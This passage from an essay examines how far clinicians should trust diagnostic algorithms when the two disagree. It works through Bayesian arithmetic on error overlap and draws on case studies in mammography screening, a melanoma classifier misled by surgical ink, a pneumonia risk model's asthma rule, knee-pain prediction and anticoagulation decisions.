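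### Whose judgement people think should prevail

In October 2019, McLennan, Meyer and colleagues (2022), in *German medical students' views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, surveyed 844 students who were just starting medical school in Munich. They asked what should happen if a physician and a well-tested, accurate algorithm differ about a treatment. The students rated each of three answers separately, so they could agree with more than one:

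| Whose judgement should prevail | Students who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| The physician's | 82.5% |
| Whichever the patient chooses | 30.5% |
| The algorithm's | 8.4% |

Nearly 92 per cent of the students on the course took part, so the result represents them well, but it is weaker evidence about anyone else. Most were about 19 and hadn't yet studied medicine, and almost two thirds felt poorly informed about AI in medicine. They also answered several years before today's systems existed, so their views could be quite different now.

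The question also combines the two arguments for the expert. A student might have chosen the physician because physicians know their patients, or because somebody has to take responsibility. The other answers give some support to each explanation, since 85.9 per cent thought it an important drawback that AI can't advise in unforeseen situations, and 81.9 per cent were concerned about uncertainty over who would be liable for an error. But 88.8 per cent considered reducing medical errors an important advantage of AI. To find out whether students believed the physician would usually be right, McLennan and colleagues would have had to ask that separately from who should decide.

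## How far a disagreement should lower trust in each side

When the physician and the algorithm disagree, you can calculate how likely each is to be right, and therefore how much confidence each answer deserves, if you know how often each makes mistakes, whether they make them on the same patients, and how common the disease is.

### A thousand cases

Suppose an expert and an algorithm each judge whether 1,000 patients have a disease, and half of them do. The expert is right 80 per cent of the time and the algorithm 90 per cent, and each is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients. Suppose also that their errors are independent given the truth, so the algorithm is just as likely to misjudge a sick patient whether the expert is right or wrong about that patient, and the same holds for healthy patients.

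| | Algorithm right | Algorithm wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert right | 720 | 80 |
| Expert wrong | 180 | 20 |

The expert and the algorithm disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, and the algorithm is right in 180 of those 260. If you know only the algorithm's answer, you should be 90 per cent confident in it. Once you learn that the expert disagrees, your confidence should fall to 69 per cent (180 out of 260). Your confidence in the expert's answer should fall from 80 per cent to 31 per cent. When the two agree, they are right in 720 of 740 cases, or 97 per cent.

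Using odds is a quicker way to get the same result. The algorithm is right nine times for every time it is wrong, and the expert is right four times for every time they are wrong. When they disagree, dividing nine by four gives odds of 2.25 to 1 in the algorithm's favour, or a 69 per cent chance that it is right.

If the expert were also right 90 per cent of the time, each answer would have a 50 per cent chance of being right. This is the numerical case for suspending judgement, and it matches the equal weight view. But suspending judgement can also be reasonable when one side is more reliable. Someone who won't believe an answer unless she is 90 per cent confident in it should suspend judgement at 69 per cent. For her to still be 90 per cent confident in the algorithm's answer after an expert like this one disagreed, the algorithm would need to be right about 97 per cent of the time.

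For the mole on the shoulder, this method gives a different result from averaging. The dermatologist's 10 per cent and the classifier's 90 per cent average to 50 per cent. Suppose 20 per cent of such moles are melanomas, and that both judges are well calibrated and independent. The classifier's evidence raises the odds of melanoma from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. The dermatologist's evidence lowers them from 1:4 to 1:9, a factor of 2.25. Combined, the evidence gives odds of 4:1, or 80 per cent. Averaging gives a lower figure because it doesn't account for how far each judge has moved from the starting rate. Still, two judges who have examined the same photograph are unlikely to be fully independent, so 80 per cent is only a rough guide.

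### Why the more accurate side is right in most disagreements

One conclusion holds even if the errors aren't independent. Let *B* be the share of cases in which both sides are right, *A* the share in which only the algorithm is right, and *E* the share in which only the expert is right. Then:

Algorithm's accuracy = *B* + *A*

Expert's accuracy = *B* + *E*

Difference in accuracy = *A* − *E*

If the algorithm is more accurate, *A* must be larger than *E*, as long as both accuracy figures come from the same cases. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right in every disagreement, so the algorithm is right in more than half of them. If a question has more than two possible answers, both sides can be wrong, so the algorithm may be right in fewer than half of the disagreements, though still more often than the expert.

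The size of its advantage depends on how often they disagree:

Algorithm's share of disagreements = 1/2 + (difference in accuracy) / (2 × disagreement rate)

In the thousand cases, this is 0.5 + 0.10/0.52, or 69 per cent. The accuracy figures of 80 and 90 per cent are compatible with anything from 100 to 300 disagreements, depending on how many errors the two sides share:

| Errors both make | Disagreements | Algorithm right when they disagree | Answer right when they agree |
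| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 300 | 67% | 100% |
| 20 (independent) | 260 | 69% | 97% |
| 60 | 180 | 78% | 93% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 89% |

Shared errors therefore weaken the case for the expert's answer when she disagrees with a more accurate algorithm. They also make agreement less reassuring. In the last row, answers on which both agree are slightly less reliable than the algorithm's answers overall, because the two disagree in every case where the algorithm does better than the expert.

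Statisticians use the same reasoning to compare two judges. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, which covers 257,671 mammograms, used McNemar's test to compare software with radiologists. This test excludes cases that both judges got right or both got wrong, and measures whether the rest split too unevenly to be explained by luck. For the classifier with 900 correct answers and the specialist with 880, the disagreements split either 110 to 90 or 30 to 10. Two equally good judges would produce a split at least as uneven as the first about one time in six, and at least as uneven as the second less than one time in 300. A clinic may therefore need to follow up several hundred disagreements before it knows whose answer to prefer.

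### How far real errors overlap

Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a study of mammograms in which software and radiologists each raised false alarms in 10 per cent of examinations, with an overlap of 13 per cent. If the false alarms were independent, about 10 per cent of each side's would be shared by the other. The false alarms therefore seem almost independent, although the exact comparison depends on how the researchers defined overlap.

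A Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD offers more detail. Two radiologists and a program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a panel discussed every woman whom at least one of them had flagged. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, report what happened next:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 women flagged |
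| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 1,858 | 263 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Software | 1,886 | 86 | 19 | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists | 629 | 360 | 9 | 1.4 |
| One radiologist and software | 632 | 244 | 61 | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 | 137 | 28.3 |

The yield rose from 0.5 cancers per 100 women to 1.4 when a second radiologist agreed with the first, and to 9.7 when the software agreed instead. The software's agreement was therefore much stronger evidence of cancer than a colleague's. This may be because the same harmless features can mislead two radiologists, or because the software was the better reader, but the table can't distinguish between these explanations.

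The panel recalled 14 per cent of the women flagged only by one radiologist and 5 per cent of those flagged only by the software, yet it found twice as many cancers in the software's group. This suggests the panel discounted the software too heavily. But the trial doesn't yet show how many cancers the panel missed among the women it didn't recall. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers plan to count the cancers that appear later. They also accept that the panel may have recalled fewer women in the software's group because the signs were harder for a radiologist to see, rather than because it mistrusted the software.

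Several programs can also share errors. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) examined eight algorithms that look for a partly or fully collapsed lung in chest X-rays. All eight gave a positive answer for 148 of the 500 patients. If half the patients had the condition, and each algorithm was 90 per cent accurate with errors independent of the others', the odds that such a unanimous answer was right would exceed 40 million to 1. The paper's percentages imply that it was right for 106 patients and wrong for 42.

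They also compared three radiologists with the algorithms. By the same arithmetic, one radiologist disagreed with the unanimous algorithms about 35 patients and was right about 18 of them. The others were right in 20 of 49 disagreements and in 8 of 15. A radiologist who contradicted all eight programs was thus right almost half the time. These figures may slightly overstate the radiologists' accuracy, since the majority opinion of five other radiologists determined the correct answers. But they show that agreement among eight programs trained on the same collection of X-rays is much weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent witnesses.

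*Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) concludes that the more closely two classifiers are correlated, the less combining them should reduce uncertainty. Elga similarly says that anyone who extends the equal weight view to many peers would have to consider how independently those peers reached their conclusions.

### One error, but not whose

When two sides disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, but their answers don't show which. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree on a test can't both be 100 per cent correct, whereas complete agreement rules out nothing. He uses this to design alarms that need no answer key. In the thousand cases, 260 disagreements mean at least 260 errors, so at least one side must have made 130 or more. If the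 clinic requires 90 per cent accuracy from both, it can tell that at least one of them falls short before it has any test results. But there would also be 260 disagreements if the expert were right 90 per cent of the time and the algorithm 80.

The same difficulty arises when you are one of the two judges, so the equal weight view doesn't let you favour your own answer. *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009) suggests, on probabilistic grounds, that this restriction may be less of a problem than it sounds.

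Suppose an expert knows that she is right 80 per cent of the time but isn't sure whether the algorithm is right 90 per cent of the time or only 70. She considers both equally likely, so her estimate of its accuracy is 80 per cent. If their errors are independent, she would disagree with the more accurate algorithm in 26 per cent of cases and with the less accurate one in 38 per cent. One disagreement is therefore slight evidence that the algorithm is the less accurate one, and her estimate should fall to 78 per cent. If a biopsy then shows that the algorithm was right, her estimate should rise to 81 per cent, and if it shows that the algorithm was wrong, it should fall to 75.

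The estimate should move even less if it rests on a long record. If the algorithm has been right in 900 of 1,000 checked cases, one more confirmed error lowers its record only from 90.0 to 89.9 per cent. A disagreement can still greatly reduce confidence in the particular answer. The same expert should lower hers from 90 per cent to 69 as soon as she disagrees with it.

A run of disagreements is more informative than a single one. If the disagreement rate rises from 26 to 38 per cent, something has probably changed, and the clinic should find out what. The algorithm's accuracy may have fallen to 70 per cent because of a new camera, or the expert's may have fallen to 65 per cent because she is overworked. Either change would produce the same rate, so the clinic needs to know the outcomes before it decides which to trust less.

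Agreement is easier to measure than outcomes, which are slow and expensive to collect, but judgements that agree can still be wrong. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested this in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, using language models that answered questions about finance. They found that 60 per cent of the wrong answers were highly consistent across variations of the task, and in 78 per cent of those the model gave the same wrong answer every time. These figures don't carry over to clinics, because a model will agree with itself more readily than an expert agrees with an algorithm. But they are a good reason not to count a second run of the same software as a check on the first.

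The recorded outcome can also be wrong, for example because a pathologist misread the biopsy. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) treats an answer key as one more test-taker. If two judges agree but conflict with the key, logic alone can't establish whether the key or the judges are wrong. A clinic should base its trust on outcomes from a source that is clearly more reliable than either the expert or the algorithm.

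### When the disease is rare

In the thousand cases, half the patients had the disease. Suppose instead that only 1 per cent have it, with the same accuracy figures and independent errors. Among 10,000 patients, the disagreements divide as follows:

| | Sick | Healthy | Chance of disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm positive, expert negative | 18 | 792 | 2.2% |
| Algorithm negative, expert positive | 8 | 1,782 | 0.4% |

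The algorithm is still right in 69 per cent of all disagreements (1,800 of 2,600), as follows from the proof, but its answer is negative in nearly all of those 1,800 cases. When it gives a positive answer and the expert disagrees, she is right almost 98 per cent of the time. At these accuracy rates, her negative answer remains more probable until about 31 per cent of the patients have the disease.

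A patient with a 2.2 per cent chance of disease is still more than twice as likely to have it as the average patient. Whether the doctor should treat the patient depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing the disease were 99 times as bad as treating a healthy patient, treatment would make sense at any probability above 1 per cent.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for both kinds of disagreement. The study covered 12 German screening sites, where radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a program. If a radiologist considered a mammogram unsuspicious but the program rated it highly suspicious, she saw an alert prompting her to look again. Among 260,739 women screened with the program, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, which led to 204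 cancer diagnoses. At least 9 per cent of the women with alerts therefore had cancer, compared with 0.6 per cent of the whole group. The true share may be higher, because radiologists rejected about half of the alerts.

In the other direction, 8,032 mammograms that the program tagged as normal went to a consensus conference, and doctors found 20 cancers (0.25 per cent). In both kinds of disagreement, the negative answer was usually right, as far as anyone knows. The alerts were still well worth a second look, because each raised the chance of cancer about fourteenfold. The program's maker took part in this research, and the researchers didn't randomly assign women to the two groups.

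When a disease is rare, the judge who misses more cases can also have the higher overall accuracy. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's software on 115,973 British mammograms. The software detected 54.1 per cent of cancers, and the first human reader detected 43.7 per cent. The software correctly cleared 94.3 per cent of healthy women, and the reader cleared 95.2 per cent. The reported detection rates imply that only about 17 in 1,000 women had cancer, so overall accuracy depends mostly on clearing healthy women. The reader's overall accuracy is about 94.3 per cent and the software's about 93.6. The reader would therefore be right in most of their disagreements, even though the software detected more cancers.

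If this software and the reader made errors independently, the chance of cancer would be about 9 per cent when the software gave a positive answer and the reader a negative one. If the software instead found every cancer the reader found and some others, the chance would be only about 3 per cent. So even when each side's error rates are known, the chance of cancer after a disagreement can differ by a factor of three, depending on how their errors are related.

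The error rates may not hold in a new setting. When the researchers installed Google's software at 12 sites, the new data differed enough that they had to adjust its threshold. People's error rates change too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared how radiologists read the same 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, in ordinary screening and in a test with this unusually high share of cancers. In ordinary screening they raised 241 correct alarms and 17 false ones. The radiologists in the test, who worked without software, raised 318 correct alarms and 126 false ones. A radiologist's alarm therefore multiplied the odds of cancer by about 14 in ordinary screening but only by 2.5 in the test. Using the test figures to judge disagreements in the clinic would give a radiologist's alarms far too little weight.

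### When to expect an exception

An average over all disagreements can mislead about a particular one, for instance when the expert knows something the algorithm doesn't. Elga imagines that you have secretly been seeding the clouds and that a weather forecaster, unaware of this, puts the chance of rain at 5 per cent. Even if you trust her judgement completely, you should adopt the figure she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than her 5 per cent. A classifier can't adjust its score for a fact it can't take as input, so the expert has to estimate the adjustment.

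Suppose that, in the original thousand cases, the expert follows the algorithm except when she notices a sign that it lacks important information, such as a treatment missing from the record. The result depends on how often that sign appears when she is right and how often when she is wrong:

| Rule | Algorithm's errors corrected | New errors introduced | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
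| Always follow the algorithm | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Override on an informative sign | 60 | 30 | 930 |
| Override on a weak sign | 50 | 100 | 850 |

The weak sign appears in 50 of the 80 disagreements in which she is right, which could easily impress her, but also in 100 of the 180 in which the algorithm is right. Since the algorithm is right 2.25 times as often as she is when they disagree, a sign justifies overriding it only if the sign is more than 2.25 times as common in the disagreements she gets right as in those the algorithm gets right. Only the informative sign meets this threshold, since it is 4.5 times as common and the weak one is about 1.1 times as common.

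The algorithm's confidence may also be useful. Suppose the algorithm is well calibrated, and is 98 per cent confident in 750 of the thousand cases and 66 per cent confident in the other 250. It is still right 900 times. The expert, who is right 80 per cent of the time in both groups, disagrees with it 159 times in the confident group and is right in only 12 of them. In the less confident group she disagrees 101 times and is right in 68. If she overrides the algorithm only in the less confident group, the number of correct answers rises to 935, even though she has no extra information and is less accurate overall.

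*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (2021) found this kind of gain in image classification, where adding a person's answer often improved a program's accuracy even when the person was less accurate than the program. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) notes that a combination method by Kerrigan and colleagues assumes the person's predictions are independent of the program's. If the photographs that make the software uncertain are also hard for the dermatologist, she will gain less by overriding it and may lose accuracy.

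Combining figures for different groups of patients can also make a disagreement look evenly balanced when it isn't. In the knee X-ray example from *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, the clinician and the algorithm look like peers overall, but each is more accurate for a different group. If their errors are independent, the algorithm is right in 79 per cent of disagreements about Black patients and 21 per cent of those about white patients. If the clinician has the figures for each group, she has good reason to prefer one answer in either case.

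### What waiting is worth

Suspending judgement has no drawback in itself, but waiting for another test usually does. Suppose the doctor in the thousand cases can order a further test that is 95 per cent accurate and whose errors are unrelated to those of the expert and the algorithm. After a disagreement, following the algorithm leaves a 31 per cent chance of error, while following the test leaves 5 per cent. The test is therefore worth waiting for if the test and the delay together do less than about 26 per cent as much harm as an error. If a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as 100 days of illness, for example, they may do as much harm as 25 days.

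The test would leave 13 errors across the 260 disagreements, compared with 80 from always following the algorithm. If the expert and the algorithm were equally accurate, the test would be worth up to 45 per cent of the cost of an error, because following either of them would be wrong in half the disagreements.

The same test would be useless when the two agree. They are wrong in only 20 of 740 such cases, or 2.7 per cent, and the test is wrong more often than that. A contrary test result would make the doctor less confident, but the shared answer would still probably be right. This supports Kempt and Nagel's rule of asking for another opinion only after a disagreement, provided the errors are independent. If the expert and the algorithm share 60 errors, 7.3 per cent of their agreed answers are wrong, and the test would be worth a little over 2 per cent as much as avoiding an error in each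 of 820 agreed cases. Its value in a disagreement would fall from 26 per cent to 17 per cent.

These limits also assume that a missed disease is as bad as a false alarm. Suppose instead that it is 19 times as bad, and that only 1 per cent of patients have the disease. If the algorithm's answer is positive and the expert's is negative, the chance of disease is 2.2 per cent. Treatment makes sense only above 5 per cent, so without a test the doctor should not treat the patient. But a positive test would raise the chance to about 30 per cent and justify treatment. The test is therefore worth ordering if it does less than about 35 per cent as much harm as an unnecessary treatment, even though the expert is almost certainly right.

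In the German screening programme, the further look itself took little time. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on examinations that the program had rated highly suspicious, compared with 30 seconds on those it had left unclassified. Recalls were a greater burden. The alerts that radiologists accepted led to 541 recalls, and doctors found cancer in 204 of the women. The other 337 had to come back but received no cancer diagnosis. The total burden also depends on how often the two sides disagree. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that simulations based on old data may underestimate the number of cases that need arbitration, and that real figures are scarce. A programme that plans for 10 disagreements per 1,000 women and gets 40 will need four times as many reviews, and women will wait longer for their results if it has too few radiologists.

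## Why knowing which indicators were used is not enough

A reviewer settling a disputed case will usually want to know which indicators each side used. Suppose the dermatologist asks this about the mole on the shoulder. She thought it benign because its border is smooth and its colour even. The company behind the classifier runs some tests and tells her that the score of 0.9 depended mainly on a violet patch near the edge of the photograph. She now knows why the two answers differ, but not which is wrong or how confident she should still be in hers.

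### What a list of indicators leaves out

The argument that such a list can't settle the matter has four steps:

1. An indicator supports the answer "melanoma" only as far as it is more common in melanomas than in benign moles of the kind in question.
2. A list of the indicators that each side used doesn't contain those frequencies.
3. The same list is therefore compatible with the dermatologist being right, with the classifier being right, and with each having correctly answered a different question.
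4. Someone who has only the list can explain the disagreement but can't work out how far to adjust her confidence in either answer.

The list leaves out how each indicator is linked to the answer in this case, and that link is what makes an indicator a reason. The link can matter a great deal. Suppose that half of all moles like this one are melanomas, and that the dermatologist is right 80 per cent of the time and the classifier 90 per cent, with independent errors, like the expert and the algorithm in the thousand cases. The chance of melanoma is then 69 per cent, as before.

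Now suppose the violet patch is ink from a surgical pen, that the classifier would have returned the same score for any mole with such a mark, and that doctors mark benign moles as often as melanomas. The output is then no evidence, so only her own answer counts, and the chance of melanoma is 20 per cent.

Although it is obvious that ink isn't a symptom of cancer, the dermatologist supplied that fact from her own knowledge, not from the list. Even she could be too quick to dismiss the ink. If her colleagues mostly mark the moles they intend to remove, a mark might be three times as common around melanomas as around benign moles. The chance of melanoma would then be 43 per cent. The ink would be evidence because it reflects her colleagues' suspicions, although she would count those suspicions twice if she had already heard about them.

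Both indicators can also be sound. Irregular borders and a blue-grey veil each suggest melanoma. If a mole has a smooth border and a veil, a dermatologist who goes by the border may call it benign while a classifier that responds to the veil calls it melanoma. Which answer is more probable depends on how often melanomas and benign moles show this combination, and few clinics will have enough examples on file to estimate this.

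### Ink on the skin

The pen mark example comes from an experiment reported in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). Researchers tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed the same 130 moles with and without a violet surgical marking, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink. Since the moles were the same, any change in the output had to come from the picture.

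Their percentages correspond to the counts below. The last column adds a dermatologist who considers the mole benign, again with even starting odds, 80 per cent accuracy and independent errors:

| Photograph | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | Odds of melanoma multiplied by | Chance of melanoma if she disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unmarked | 22 | 17 | 6.0 | 60% |
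| Marked | 23 | 58 | 1.8 | 32% |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 36 | 90% |

With ink in the image, the classifier flagged more than half of the benign moles, 41 more than without it. But a dermatologist who learns this shouldn't simply disregard a flag on a marked mole. Doing so would leave the estimated chance of melanoma at 20 per cent, when on these figures it is 32. The scores still separated melanomas from benign moles quite well. A randomly chosen melanoma scored higher than a randomly chosen benign mole 92 per cent of the time with ink, compared with 97 per cent without it.

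So she needs to know how much the ink mattered, not just that it did. The experiment included only 23 melanomas, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it suggests a simple remedy. Cropping the picture and running the classifier again gave better results than even the unmarked photographs, perhaps because other things around the mole had also been raising the scores.

The researchers suggest that ink was common in the melanoma photographs the developers used to train the classifier. If so, the classifier had picked up a real pattern in those photographs, and it would have done well on any test collection that doctors put together in the same way.

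### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

A pattern can hold among a hospital's own patients and still mislead the doctors who use it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large project in the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the programs produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

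Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, another account of the project, when the team asked the doctors about the rule, they said after some thought that it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment there was so effective that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

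Suppose that asthmatic patients usually receive intensive care, that 5 in 100 die under it, and that 30 in 100 would die at home. An algorithm that puts their risk of death at 5 per cent is right about the usual treatment, and a doctor who puts it at 30 per cent is right about what would happen if she sent them home. Averaging the two figures gives 17.5 per cent, which is not the risk in either setting. The figures conflict only when somebody reads the algorithm's as advice about whom to admit. Caruana (2022) therefore regards the unaltered model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

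This case is a problem for Mishra's argument that clinicians can decide how far to rely on an opaque model from the accuracy of its outputs, without knowing how it produces them. He adds that developers should report how often the clinician and the model were each right when they disagreed. That is good advice for moles, but it would have failed for pneumonia. Suppose a doctor labels a hundred asthmatic patients high-risk and the software labels them low-risk. The files show that 95 survived, so the software seems to have been right in 95 of the 100 disagreements. If a hospital trusted it on this basis and sent all hundred home, 30 of them would die.

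Mishra could reply that this is the wrong record, and that the hospital needs one showing what happens to patients whom doctors send home. That is true, but collecting it would require sending asthmatic patients home, and Caruana and colleagues point out that changing or randomising patients' care to get better data is usually unethical. The hospital therefore has to find out why asthma is associated with survival in its files before it can tell which question it can use the record to answer.

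Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one set of patients, a network ranked a patient who died as higher risk than a survivor 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team still chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the same pattern about asthma, they could correct that pattern by changing a single weight.

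They could also have repaired the network, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they worried that it might contain other patterns of this kind that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially intensive treatment, and a network that had learned to rate them as low-risk would have recommended sending them home. Choosing a less accurate model was cautious, but such a model misjudges more patients for ordinary reasons.

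Caruana and colleagues later built a model that people could read and that was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on 14,199 patients. It again linked asthma to lower risk, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that patients with the latter two conditions had also received earlier or more intensive care, but they wanted further investigation before removing either link. This is a sensible response to a surprising indicator, since the model might have been right about one of the two.

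### Knee pain that the standard grade missed

Doctors had good reason to distrust the algorithm in the ink and asthma cases. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a case in which the medical standard was the weak point. Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from research on white British people decades ago. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients, and most of the difference remains when researchers compare patients with the same grade. One explanation is that the extra pain has causes outside the knee, such as stress.

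Researchers trained a network on X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict each patient's reported pain rather than a radiologist's grade, then tested it on another 1,295 patients. The standard grade accounted for 9 per cent of the difference in pain between Black patients and the rest, and the network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. Apparently, some of the pain that doctors might have attributed to stress showed signs on the X-rays.

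Nobody knows which features of the knee the network responds to. The standard grade and the other features that radiologists usually record explained only 73 per cent of the variation in its predictions. A doctor who asked for its indicators would therefore learn, at best, that some of them aren't in the textbook, which is also true of the ink.

Researchers could tell the two cases apart only by testing the link between the indicator and the answer. Removing the ink made the classifier more accurate. The knee team found that their network's predictions still tracked pain among patients of the same race and similar income, so it wasn't merely detecting who was Black or poor. They also found no sign that it relied on stray marks in the images. When they trained it without any Black patients, its advantage over the standard grade in explaining the racial difference in pain roughly halved, which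 suggests that the missing indicators show up in a more varied group of knees.

These results don't mean that a doctor should accept the network's prediction about a particular knee. Its predictions explained 16 per cent of the variation in pain among patients, compared with 10 per cent for the standard grade, so both are weak evidence about any one patient's pain. *Enabling Fairness* also notes that the researchers attributed the extra pain to the knee without giving a causal explanation. They estimated that using the network's predictions would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for surgery from 11 to 22 per cent, but they couldn't test whether those patients would be better off.

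A doctor who rejected every output based on an unfamiliar indicator would have been right to distrust the ink, but she would also have missed whatever the network had found in the knees.

### What a physician and a treatment recommender disagree about

In all three cases, researchers could compare the outputs with a diagnosis, a death or a pain score. Pozzi and colleagues think that the usual focus on diagnosis makes disagreements look simpler than they are. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease arrives at the emergency department with a clot in the lung. A treatment recommender called PE-TER, which has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as physicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The physician, Dr Parker, recommends none. Guidelines don't settle which recommendation is right, because very small clots may not need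 treatment in people who bleed easily and the evidence is mixed.

Pozzi and colleagues distinguish several sources of such a disagreement and hold that different sources call for different responses. They match only some of the responses to the sources, so the last column here extends their account:

| Source | In the case of the clot | What would help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Dr Parker can see that the patient is stable, while PE-TER may have only the scan | Find out whether the missing fact would change the recommendation |
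| Weight of the evidence | Both have the history of bleeding, but one treats it as more serious | Look up how often such patients bleed again on the drug |
| Risk | One guards against a further clot, the other against bleeding | Put figures on both dangers and compare them with the same baseline |
| Values | The patient dreads another bleed more than anyone had assumed | Ask the patient |

A list of indicators wouldn't show which row applies. Suppose the two sides agree on what each treatment would do to 100 patients like this one:

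| Treatment | Dangerous clots | Major bleeds | Total harm if a clot counts double | Total harm if both count the same |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full dose | 1 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| No drug | 4 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Short course | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

If PE-TER's recommendation is based on treating a clot as twice as bad as a bleed, a full dose is better than no drug, but if Dr Parker thinks the two are equally bad, no drug is better. They have used the same scan, history and figures, and no further test on the patient will resolve their disagreement.

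Dr Parker might instead accept that a clot is twice as bad as a major bleed, but know from talking to the patient that the earlier bleeding was far worse than you would think from the record. If that raises major bleeds on a full dose from 5 to 9, the total harm from a full dose becomes 11, and giving no drug is better even on PE-TER's scale. She would recommend the same treatment as before and point to the same item in the history. Here, though, the disagreement is about a fact, and correcting the record might change PE-TER's recommendation.

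The short course of blood thinners, which Pozzi and colleagues offer as a middle way, does best in both columns because of its effects on patients, not because it lies halfway between the two recommendations. If it led to 3 dangerous clots and 4 major bleeds, it would be the worst of the three in both columns. A physician who compromises merely because she and the software disagree could choose a treatment that neither side's reasons support.

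Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that a physician may not be able to tell which source she is dealing with. The more kinds of evidence PE-TER can process, the harder it is for Dr Parker to see how much weight each had. They also ask how software could quantify the severity of an earlier bleed without considering how much the patient could benefit from treatment. Developers can include the expected benefit in the calculation, but someone still has to decide how much benefit is worth how much bleeding, and the recommendation will rarely show that decision.

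One of their claims needs more caution, because different indicators don't guarantee independent errors. They argue that a physician and an algorithm that track different indicators are independent sources, so a disagreement may reflect complementary views of the patient and not a mistake by either. But suppose another doctor shaved a patient's mole last year and the scar made its border irregular and its colour patchy. A dermatologist who went by the border and a classifier that responded to the colour would both be wrong because of the scar, so their agreement would be very weak evidence for the diagnosis.

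### Whether clinics should have a protocol

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that a standard protocol for all disagreements is undesirable, because the sources of disagreement vary too much and both sides may be right for different reasons, or both may be wrong. This is a good argument against any protocol that fixes in advance which side to follow. Doctors who always deferred to the algorithm would have sent the asthmatic patients home. If the physician's view had always prevailed, doctors would have kept looking outside the knee for the cause of pain that began inside it, and a second physician who had learned the same grading scale would hardly have helped.

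A protocol could instead require physicians to check whether the software answers the question they are asking, whether either side has information the other lacks, and whether something irrelevant in the input changes the output. If the remaining dispute is about which harm is worse, physicians would take it to the patient. Most of these questions come from Pozzi and colleagues' own account.

Leaving everything to judgement has drawbacks that they don't discuss. Working out what kind of disagreement you are in is itself a clinical judgement, and the many comparisons between clinicians and formulas give reason to doubt that people do it well without help. The judges in Kentucky had plenty of freedom to respond to each defendant's circumstances, and they used it unevenly.

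Deliberation also takes time, which is Pozzi and colleagues' own objection to second opinions. A physician with a short list of questions will probably deliberate faster than one without. The list would also help the clinic learn from its disagreements, since its records would show what each physician had checked.

Their argument does succeed against using a single protocol for every kind of dispute. A dermatology clinic could end its protocol with a fixed rule, such as removing any disputed mole if the checks turn up nothing, because the question is always the same and the clinic could tell from the biopsies whether the rule was working. A fixed rule for small clots would be a mistake, since two patients with identical scans may reasonably want different treatments.

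### Examining reasons without favouring your own

All this assumes that experts can examine an algorithm's reasons fairly. Christensen's principle of Independence, which bars you from using the disputed reasoning to discredit the other side, suggests that they often can't. The dermatologist would examine the classifier's reasons using the same training that produced her own answer. If she learns that the score depended on a blue-grey area, she may look again, decide it is ordinary pigment and not a veil, and dismiss the output. She would have gained nothing by looking, because she would have suspected melanoma in the first place if the area had looked like a veil to her.

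Experts are also likely to look for faults mainly when the algorithm contradicts them. Pozzi and colleagues criticise the rule of disagreement because it lets physicians use software as a "confirmation machine" whose output needs explaining only when they disagree with it. They argue that nobody is entitled to treat agreement and disagreement so differently without knowing beforehand who is right.

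The damage can be considerable. Suppose the expert in the thousand cases examines the algorithm's reasons after every disagreement and finds something that looks wrong in 60 per cent of the disagreements, whether or not the algorithm is right. If she overrides it on those grounds, she gets 840 answers right instead of the 900 she would have got without looking at the reasons.

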